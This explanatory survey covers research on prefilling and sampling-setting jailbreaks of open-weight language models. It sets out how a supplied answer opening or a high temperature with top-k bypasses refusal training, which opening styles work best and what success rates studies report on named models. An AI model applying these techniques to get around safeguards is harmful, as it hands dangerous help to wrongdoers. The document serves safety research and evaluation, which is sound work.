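# Prefilling and decoding-time jailbreaks of open-weight language models

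## What can someone who holds a model's weights control that an API user cannot?

A jailbreak gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In most jailbreaks, the attacker changes the request by rewording it, placing it in a story or adding strings of text until the model complies. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can also use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue (early papers call this priming). They can also change the decoding, the procedure that picks each next word from the model's predictions.

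Prefilling and decoding-time jailbreaks matter most for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Anyone with the hardware can download these models' trained parameters (the weights) and run them. An API-only model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it only through requests that the provider can check.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or the output reaches a length limit.

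To make a language model hold a conversation, developers train it on text in a fixed layout called the chat template. Markers in the template show where the user's text starts and stops and where the model's answer begins. When someone types a question into a chat application, the software wraps the question in these markers, adds the marker that opens the model's turn, and passes the whole string to the model. Many recent models also have markers for reasoning that comes before the final answer.

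Write x for the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The model supplies, at step t,

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

or in words, P(next token | request, answer so far). The probability of a complete answer is the product of these terms, one for each token.

According to Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, refusal training often teaches a model to assign high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful request. Once the answer begins with "I cannot", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation, because the model conditions on that opening. An opening that agrees to help similarly makes compliance more likely.

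### Writing the opening of the answer

A model normally writes its whole answer itself, but nothing in the computation records who wrote the tokens so far. They sit in the same input as the request, so whoever assembles that input can add text after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model will continue it as if it had already started answering.

The French company Mistral gives a harmless example in a guide for developers, Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases*. The user writes "Hi there!", the developer opens the reply with "I'm kind", and the model goes on with "and new here, so please bear with me". For a harmful request the stock opening is "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of what the user asked for. If the attacker fixes the first k tokens, marked here with hats, the model produces its first token of its own at position k+1:

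yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The weights are the same as before, and so is the request. To see what has changed, split the probability of a compliant answer into two factors:

P(compliant answer | x) = P(compliant opening | x) × P(rest of the answer | x, compliant opening)

Refusal training can make a model very unlikely to begin a harmful answer. Prefilling supplies that beginning, which raises its probability to 1, so the only protection left is whatever the training did to the probability that the model continues the answer. That protection is often weak. Struppek and colleagues report success rates for prefilling attacks that frequently exceed 95%.

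*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that an attacker can obtain the model's next-token prediction for any input. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this. The attacker needs no training run, search or understanding of the model's internals.

Prefilling sets the start of the model's answer, whereas an adversarial prompt changes x and leaves the model to begin the answer itself. Vega and colleagues compare their method with the prompt optimisation of Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 searched for strings of text that make a model begin its answer agreeably. That search assumes a fixed template in which the attacker can add nothing after the marker that opens the model's turn. The assumption is sensible when the model runs on somebody else's server, but attackers who run the model on their own machine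 can add text there. Optimisation can take one to two hours per request, whereas a helper model working in batches wrote the openings in about a second each, and Vega and colleagues expect that a person could write one in under a minute.

In fine-tuning, the attacker trains the model further, sometimes on only a few examples, until it stops refusing. Abliteration edits the weights directly to remove the tendency to refuse. Both produce a model that complies with plain requests. Prefilling doesn't change the model, so the model will probably refuse the next request unless the attacker writes the opening of that answer too.

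### Changing how the next token is drawn

A decoding rule chooses the next token using the model's probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, except for small numerical differences. Most chat software instead draws tokens at random from those probabilities, and a few settings affect the draw.

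At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one flattens them so that unlikely tokens have a better chance, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies from step to step.

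Take a harmful request and suppose, unrealistically, that the first token has only two possible values: one that begins a refusal, with probability 0.99, and one that begins a compliant answer, with probability 0.01. At temperature 2 the software takes square roots, which are about 0.995 and 0.1. Rescaled, they give

P(compliance) = 0.1 / (0.995 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09

The chance of a compliant opening has gone up ninefold without any change to the request or the weights. At temperature 0.5, it would fall to about 0.0001. The model would never produce a compliant opening under greedy decoding, or with a top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1, since the refusal token alone already covers 95% of the probability.

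In terms of the two factors above, changing the sampling settings can raise the probability of a compliant opening but does not force it to 1. The change also affects every later token. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given point, and a high temperature makes those more likely too, so the attacker may get past the refusal but receive gibberish. The two-token example cannot show whether that risk is ever worth taking.

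The person who runs the model chooses all of these settings. Developers of open-weight models often publish recommended values in a file that comes with the weights, but users don't have to follow them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with such defaults.

### What the provider of an API controls

A provider that runs the model itself can keep the template on its own server and accept only the user's part of it. Vega and colleagues point out that this blocks prefilling whether or not the weights are public, because the provider assembles the input. But if the weights are public, the provider cannot stop a customer from downloading the same model and running it elsewhere.

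The provider can also fix or limit the sampling settings and filter the model's inputs and outputs. A user who runs the model locally can leave the filters out, as Struppek and colleagues note, so open-weight models have to rely mainly on safeguards trained into their weights.

Prefilling is also useful to honest developers, and some API providers have allowed it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used to recommend it. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format or keeping a character consistent in role-play.

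Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was released without support for it on February 5, 2026, as was Claude Fable 5 in June. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 also return an error when a request includes a prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. Support lasted longest in the small models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* says that Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefill when its reasoning mode is off, while Haiku 5.5, released in October, never does. Sonnet 4.5 also accepts one, but in September Anthropic scheduled its retirement from the API for November 30.

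The migration guides give no reason for the change, so calling it a safety measure would be a guess, though one detail suggests it may have been. Anthropic lists what developers had been using prefills for and offers a replacement for each use. One listed use is avoiding "unwanted refusals", for which Anthropic suggests clearer instructions in the user's message instead.

Anthropic has also stopped API users from changing the sampling settings on its new models. According to its release notes, starting with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, these models return an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. On Fable 5, Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate models that look for dangerous content, on both the request and the answer as it is generated.

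Other companies still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's current reference page, *Chat Completions API*, describes a beta option that forces the model to begin with text the caller supplies. In reasoning mode, the caller can supply the reasoning too. DeepSeek gives callers less control over sampling. Temperature has no effect in reasoning mode, and on one of its two current models the API ignores the caller's top-p outside that mode. The API can also cut off an answer that triggers its content filter. Mistral's *Agents* reference page documents a similar prefilling option, along with moderation filters that the customer can turn on. Mistral's older guide notes that prefilling can make a model answer "in scenarios it would normally refuse", and presents this as a sign of how adaptable the feature is.

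Companies that host other developers' models also offer prefilling. Huawei Cloud documented prefix completion for hosted models, including DeepSeek's, on a page updated in August 2026, and Groq, an American hosting company, gives instructions for prefilling a Llama model. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes the same feature for Qwen. In January 2026, Li and colleagues also counted Google's Gemini 3 among the services that allow user-defined prefixes. They also warned about plain text-completion interfaces, which pass the user's raw string to the model, so the user writes the whole template, including the model's turn.

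DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, so an attacker can prefill those models without the prefix options in the companies' APIs. When a model is available only through an API, a prefix option gives the attacker control they would not otherwise have, although the provider's filters still apply.

### How researchers count successes

Studies of these attacks report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer that a judge deems harmful. The judge may be a person, but in large studies it is nearly always another language model trained or instructed to classify answers. Papers differ on two choices that can change the rate a great deal.

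Someone who holds a model's weights controls the number of attempts. In the two-token example, a compliant opening has a 1% chance at temperature 1, so the chance of getting at least one in 115 independent attempts is about 69%. Struppek and colleagues made that many attempts per request, using 23 kinds of opening with five variants each. Their most generous measure counts a request as broken if any of the 115 attempts produced a harmful answer. A second measure takes the best kind of opening and allows it five tries per request. For a fair comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, which shows how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

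The other choice is what the judge counts as harmful. Li and colleagues had one classifier judge each response nine times and took the majority verdict. They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe, so an attack could count as successful even if the model refused in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues used a stricter test for their main figures, which count a response as harmful only if two classifiers agree and one of them rates the answer's practical help to a wrongdoer at 4 or more out of 5. Neither classifier sees the prefilled text, which could make a harmless continuation seem harmful.

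Judges also make mistakes. Vega and colleagues used the classifier Llama Guard to assess prefilled answers from a small Llama 2 model, and it flagged 66% of them. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at 91%. The classifier seemed to give too much weight to phrases such as "I'm sorry" in answers that went on to supply the harmful content. But the human count was generous, since it included any answer in which the model complied. Some of those answers were very general, and some may have been wrong.

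## How often does writing the opening defeat refusal, and why?

In 2023 Vega and colleagues tested prefilling on two early families of open chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used 485 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. Without a prefill, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 0.4% of them, as judged by people. An opening that only agreed to help raised this to 35%. An opening that also began the requested content and broke off partway through a sentence raised it to 91%. The researchers designed this second opening because they suspected that a model in the middle of a compliant sentence would seldom switch to refusing.

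The classifier Llama Guard flagged about 85% of Vicuna's answers both when the opening simply agreed to the request and when it was longer.

### Success rates on more recent models

Struppek and colleagues ran a much larger test in February 2026 on 50 open-weight models from six developers, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The main set of requests, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful entries, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers generated most of the openings with an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3, so producing them took no special skill.

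The main figures use the strict two-classifier test. The attack used the single kind of opening that worked best on each model, with five tries per request. It succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and more than 90% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS, although the GPT-OSS figure depends on skipping the model's reasoning. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, was much more resistant, with a success rate of about 32%.

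An attacker who tried all 115 openings got a harmful answer to nearly every request on almost every model. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the attacker got a harmful answer to 75% of requests.

Models differ in how much of this comes from the openings and how much from trying 115 times. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 attempts without a prefill, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points over the same number of attempts. Most of the Llama 3 and 4 models also often gave harmful answers when requests were simply repeated. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most reliably without a prefill, and for them the opening accounts for most of the rise.

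Larger models were no safer. Within most families, the attack's success rate hardly changed with size, and in one line of Qwen3 reasoning models the larger versions were less safe. Li and colleagues also found no consistent relation between size and safety across their 32 models. Vega and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 resisted somewhat better than the smaller one, but later results have not supported that pattern.

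All 50 models came out before February 2026, so these figures don't cover the open-weight models that developers have released since then.

### Which openings work

Across six leading models, Struppek and colleagues found that the stock opening, generic agreement that doesn't mention the topic, succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average. Agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. The three most successful kinds of opening averaged between 67% and 74%. One imitated an internal system message, another cited invented scholarly sources on the topic, and the third started a sequence of instructions for the model to complete. Openings that scrambled the text, for instance by reversing it, succeeded least often.

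In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) show that small changes to the opening can greatly affect how often it works. They tried three simple variants of the stock opening on 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if any variant worked. The attack succeeded on 22% of requests with Gemma 7B, 90% with Llama 3.1 8B and 99% with Qwen3 8B. On the Qwen model, the standard wording alone succeeded on 61%, and a trivial formatting change raised this to 98%. The same change did not help on Llama. The stock phrase may underperform partly because none of the three models naturally starts an answer with "Sure".

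Qwen3 8B was also the model least likely to comply with the plain requests. A developer who tests only ordinary refusals could therefore rank these models in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The figures come from one automated judge and one run per prompt, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between 22% and 99% is far too large for these limitations to explain.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also used optimisation to search for a string to place at the start of the answer. On Gemma, this method had a 31% success rate, against 22% for the simple openings. On the other two models, it did worse than the simple openings and took far more computing time.

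### Where reasoning models resisted

On a reasoning model, an attacker can put the opening in the reasoning or in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues normally put the opening at the start of the reasoning. The Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GLM and Kimi models then usually produced the harmful text in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is fair when the attacker runs the model and can read all its output. When they reviewed successful attacks by hand, they found that the material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. The same attack would expose less harmful text on a service that hides the reasoning.

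GPT-OSS resisted prefills placed in its reasoning. With all 115 openings tried on each request, the 120-billion-parameter version gave a harmful answer to only 25% of requests. It usually wrote a short explanation of why it would not help and then refused. But anyone running the model can leave the reasoning stage empty and prefill the final answer instead, which raised the rate to at least 99% on both GPT-OSS models.

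Struppek and colleagues then tried openings that imitate a particular model's way of reasoning about a request. One of these succeeded 92.2% of the time on GPT-OSS without emptying the reasoning stage. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening raised the success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early brought it to 83.8%. The researchers did little tuning to get these results. The newer models' resistance held mainly against attackers who used the same openings on every model.

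Li and colleagues also found that reasoning had a protective effect. With their strongest opening, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests when it did not reason first, and to none when it did. The 35.2% is far below the 99% that Struppek and colleagues reported, but Li and colleagues used openings of one style, whereas Struppek and colleagues counted the best of 115.

### Are the answers any use?

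Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, because that would have required experts in dangerous fields. They expect most of the answers to be correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. However, prefilling can lower a model's accuracy, and they measured this effect.

GPT-OSS-120B normally scores 96.2% on the MATH-500 mathematics test. Leaving the reasoning stage empty and prefilling the answer lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the kind of opening. The three most effective kinds lowered it by 17, 38 and 34 points. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the average drop was about 15 points. The tailored opening, which keeps some reasoning, lowered the score by less than 5 points on either test and also produced much longer harmful answers. Qwen3-Next's scores fell only a little with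 most openings.

Whether this matters depends on the request. Many of the test questions need only general information, which a model can recall without working anything out. The study included no highly specialised requests, such as how to convert one named compound into another under given conditions. An attacker who used the easy bypass to get that kind of help from GPT-OSS would get worse answers, but nobody has measured how much worse. The success rates are therefore good evidence that the models stop refusing, but weaker evidence of how much practical help a wrongdoer gets.

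The automated judges are a smaller worry. Struppek and colleagues checked a number of answers by hand and found that the judges had made a few errors in both directions, but not enough to change the trends.

### The same words in a different place

Li and colleagues, who work at Huawei, isolated the effect of position. They had a language model write a few lines that resemble the start of a willing train of thought. They then put these lines either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's answer. The two inputs contain the same text in a different order:

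- request, added lines, markers that open the model's turn
- request, markers that open the model's turn, added lines

Placing the lines at the end of the prompt raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points with reasoning off and 2.8 with it on. Placing them at the start of the answer raised it by 41.4 and 34.6 points. The rate for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

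Some of this gap comes from counting unsafe reasoning as a success, because their classifier tended to flag reasoning that discussed a harmful request before refusing it. In their breakdown for nine reasoning models on one set of requests, the success rate for final answers alone was 16.6% with the lines at the start of the answer and 8.5% with them at the end of the prompt. When either unsafe reasoning or an unsafe final answer counted as a success, the rates were 32.5% and 11.8%. Position still made a difference under the stricter count, but the ratio was roughly half what one might have inferred from the reasoning alone.

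The attack also worked on some commercial services. On AdvBench, it raised the success rate from 0.8% to 83.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 through its prefix option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted prefills, but its rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%, and it mostly refused directly. A model can therefore continue from a supplied opening and still refuse, though an outside test cannot show whether this is due to the model's training or another protection on the service. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, possibly only because the service did not treat the supplied text as the start of the answer.

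Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to training. Developers train models to refuse after harmful text in the user's turn, but rarely train them on harmful text in the model's own turn. Li and colleagues also point to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. If attention falls mostly on the latest tokens, the model relies mainly on neutral markers when the lines are in the prompt, but on the lines themselves when they open the answer. They call this a simplified proof, but the result depends on attention being concentrated in this way, which they assume.

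### Shallow safety alignment

The best-known explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). They argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

To test it, they compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, the versions that have learned to predict text but have had no training in refusal. They gave both versions 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared the predictions at every position k in the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

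D(k) = Σ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log [ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D(k) is zero when the two models make identical predictions. D(k) was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that, which means the chat model predicted the later tokens much as the base model would.

The researchers also tested the reverse, starting base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin one.

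Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise. When Qi and colleagues prefilled more and more tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

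In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason why safety training mainly affects the start of a refusal. When developers train a model on example refusals, the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the next word of the refusal. Training pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is strong at the start of a refusal, where p is small. It is weaker later on, because the base model already assigns the next word a higher probability.

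Their proof assumes that p gets very close to 1. In the two Llama models they measured, p levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave half the maximum push. The argument explains why training affects the early tokens more, but not why it would leave the later ones almost unchanged.

They also found that harmful text inserted partway through a refusal can defeat it about as often as harmful text at the start. They gave a Llama 2 chat model further standard safety training, then inserted 25 tokens of a harmful answer at a random place inside a refusal. The model went on to produce harmful text in 76.6% of cases, compared with 75.3% when 25 tokens came at the start.

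### The pull of ordinary text continuation

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, asks whether the model complies because it fails to represent the request as harmful, or complies even though it does. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the prompt. In four small models, the requests that the models answered after "Sure, here is" scored 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1 on average, about as high as the requests they refused.

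Part of this result is true by construction, because the model processes the request before the prefill, so the prefill cannot change the activations that the probe reads. But the result rules out the explanation that these models comply because they fail to detect the harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a related pattern in jailbreaks that change the prompt, where signs of harm appear in the activations while the model is writing the harmful answer.

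Kwon then blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. The results barely changed when Kwon instead removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the input, or blocked the prefill only for later tokens. This tests the role of attention more directly than Li and colleagues' argument does.

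The base model results are the most informative because a base model has no refusal training for the prefill to overcome. The same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base model, while the control left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%. Most of the prefill's effect therefore seems to come from ordinary text prediction. Safety training also contributed, since when the intervention took probability away from compliant words, the chat model moved about eight times as much of it to refusal words as the base model did.

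These models are small, and Kwon detected refusals by matching stock phrases, though a separate check for harmful content gave similar results. Blocking attention restored only a quarter of refusals, so the prefill must also suppress them in other ways. The return of refusals did not clearly replicate in the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

Kwon's findings are compatible with shallow alignment, which explains why a model can pass ordinary safety tests and fail as soon as someone else writes its opening. But shallow alignment doesn't explain why the choice of opening matters so much. If it were the whole explanation, any opening that avoids a refusal should work, yet one that cheerfully promised a poem produced no harmful instructions. Text continuation does explain the difference, because a vague promise to help has many harmless continuations and a half-written instruction has few. When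 Kwon added the internal signal for harm back in during the answer, the model returned to refusing in 86% of cases after a very short opening, but in no more than 12% after a long, specific one.

Neither account explains why some models still refuse after a compliant opening. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis often saw Gemma 7B go along with the opening and then refuse in the next sentence, even when this made the response less coherent. Their paper doesn't establish the cause, but training can produce this behavior, and Qi and colleagues used it to do so deliberately.

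Shallow alignment may also let attackers bypass refusal without writing the opening. If a refusal depends mainly on its first few tokens, randomly sampling different ones could be enough to prevent it.

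## Can changing only the sampling settings defeat refusal?

The best-known claim that changing only the sampling settings can defeat refusal comes from Huang, Gupta and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They left harmful requests unchanged and varied how the answer's tokens were sampled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. For each request, Huang and colleagues drew eight answers at each of 49 settings of temperature, top-k and top-p, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the answer it rated most harmful, and a separate classifier decided whether that answer counted as a success.

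The attack, which changes a few sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Huang and colleagues reported 31% for GCG, the prompt optimisation method of Zou and colleagues.

### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft object that the two percentages measure different things. For each request, GCG improved a string of text over 500 steps, and the model then answered the final version once. That answer was harmful for 31% of requests. The 89% is, in effect, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers was harmful.

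Suppose the model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, independently of the other tries. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² = 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

If one success in 392 attempts is enough, a request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 would almost always count as broken. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during optimization and counting a success if any of them worked.

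This shows that the comparison with GCG is unsound, but the settings may still have an effect. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 answers per request at every setting, so they could compare one try with many at the same setting. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, whereas Huang and colleagues had stopped at 1.0.

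On the 13-billion-parameter model, about 20% of single tries succeeded at every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, k and p.

Both results can be true because temperature changed how the successes were spread over the requests. As it rose, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. Take an invented set of 100 requests. At a low temperature the model always answers 20 of them and always refuses the other 80, so the success rate is 20% however often the attacker asks. At a high temperature it answers the 20 with probability 0.8 and the 80 with probability 0.05:

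- one try: (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.05) / 100 = 20%
- best of 49 tries: (20 + 80 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁹)) / 100 ≈ 94%

The average hasn't moved, but an attacker who keeps asking now gets an answer to almost everything.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that sampling settings do not raise jailbreak success by themselves, and that the gain comes from combining very random sampling with many tries. This fits the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, but it fits those for the 7-billion-parameter model less well, because the smaller model's single-try success rose more clearly with temperature.

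Chouldechova and colleagues also tried plain repetition on 160 requests from another jailbreak study. At temperature 2.0, the smaller Llama 2 model gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 50 tries. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study scored 88%, under a different judge. But many of the requests are mild, as they point out, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger. It is still a good reason to compare any new jailbreak with simple repetition.

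### How much the judge adds

Repeated sampling also gives the classifier that judges the responses more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of refusals and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 refusals about 98% of the time.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large the effect of the judge can be. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, without rewording them. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The share of requests with at least one success depended on the test:

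| Test of success | Requests broken within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues' classifier | 80% |
| A language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some of the answers that passed the looser tests were incoherent text containing words from the request. The classifier behind the 89% figure may therefore have overcounted successes, though on some other attacks it counted fewer than the language model did.

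Even the lowest figure is much higher than the single-try result, where none of the three automated tests found a success on any of the 50 requests. At least for this 2023 model, repeating requests at an ordinary temperature was enough to get past some refusals.

That zero is also hard to reconcile with the 20% single-try rate in the Microsoft replication. The requests differed, and so may have the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists control of the system prompt among the things earlier decoding attacks relied on, including the attack by Huang and colleagues. If so, those attacks changed more than the sampling settings.

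### Newer models at high temperatures

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. They collected the requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each request at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

At temperature 2.0, a single draw was still a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average. But 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, got a coherent answer rather than a refusal in at least one of the ten draws. At temperature 1.0, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the rate from 3.2% to 15.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.9% to 38.2% for Gemma 4 E4B.

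These failures were concentrated in some of the requests. If every request had an 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57% of them would have lost it at least once in ten draws. Part of the 8.1% was gibberish, which Howard and colleagues did not count as an answer.

Single-try refusal weakens here as temperature rises, while the Microsoft average stays flat at 20%, because the two results cover different sets of requests. Howard and colleagues followed only requests that the model had refused under greedy decoding, so randomness could only remove refusals. The Microsoft average also includes requests that the model usually answers, and randomness can turn some of those answers into refusals. Howard and colleagues' figures overstate the danger, since they include any answer that isn't a refusal, and some of the refused requests were harmless.

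When sampling changes a refusal, it tends to do so early in the answer. For requests that Qwen2.5 7B had refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its answers at temperature 2.0 departed from the greedy wording within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a known refusal phrase, and the rest still refused, but in different words. Shallow safety alignment would predict this early divergence.

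High temperatures can also make the text incoherent. With Llama 3.1's default top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0. Howard and colleagues got coherent answers from that model only after switching it to a newer rule for discarding unlikely tokens. The other six models kept their default limits, which combine top-p with top-k. An attacker therefore gains from a high temperature only if some other setting removes the least likely tokens.

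Raising the temperature can also strengthen an attack that changes the prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of one such attack, LAA, rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. With another, AutoDAN, the effect of temperature depended on the persona the researchers gave the model.

### Searching for a harmful answer

Random sampling finds rare answers slowly. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, built a system called BOA that searches for them. Given a model, a request and a sampling setting, it looks for any harmful answer r, n tokens long, whose probability passes a threshold:

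P(r | x) ≥ ε × Lₙ

Here Lₙ is the expected probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary answer. Lin and colleagues estimated it from harmless requests. The threshold has to be relative because any particular long answer is extremely improbable. In most tests, ε was 10⁻⁴.

BOA first samples ten answers normally. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations for up to ten minutes per request, using a judge's scores of partial answers to decide which branches to follow. When BOA looks ahead along a branch, it picks the early tokens with equal probability from those the sampling settings allow, because following the model's probabilities would mostly lead to refusals.

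Lin and colleagues ran BOA on 128 requests. With Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9), BOA found a harmful answer to 24% of them, compared with 11.7% for ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. Under top-k sampling, with k at 5, 10 or 20, BOA found harmful answers to over 90% of the requests.

Top-p and top-k differ so much because top-p can remove every alternative to a refusal when one token has nearly all the probability, as in the earlier two-token example. A top-k of 5 always keeps five tokens, however improbable four of them are.

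For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no harmful answer at the default setting but found one at the alternative settings. Lin and colleagues take this as support for Huang and colleagues' suggestion that safety training overfits to the default settings. A simpler possible explanation is that the default is fairly narrow, so many other settings would open more routes to a harmful answer even if developers had trained the model without any particular setting in mind. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

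A failed search does not prove that a request is safe, because BOA may have run out of time, as it did on 69.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B at the default setting. Its successes depend on the judge model, which Lin and colleagues chose because it gave the highest discovery rate in trials. That criterion could favour a model that guides the search well or, equally, a lenient one.

Wide sampling does not always defeat refusal. Lin and colleagues also tested a model after latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations and train it to behave safely anyway. BOA found no harmful answers at the default setting and, with a top-k of 5, found them for three of the 128 requests (2.3%).

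### What a test at one setting can miss

The Microsoft replication measures how often the model gives harmful answers, while BOA measures whether a harmful answer is reachable. Switching to top-k could make one reachable for most requests while barely changing the average success rate of a single attempt. The 90% therefore does not mean that an attacker who switches to top-k will get a harmful answer in nine out of ten attempts.

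Lin and colleagues describe their threshold as covering answers that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but this is only a rough guide because the threshold applies to one exact sequence of tokens. How often a user would see any harmful answer depends on the combined probability of all harmful answers.

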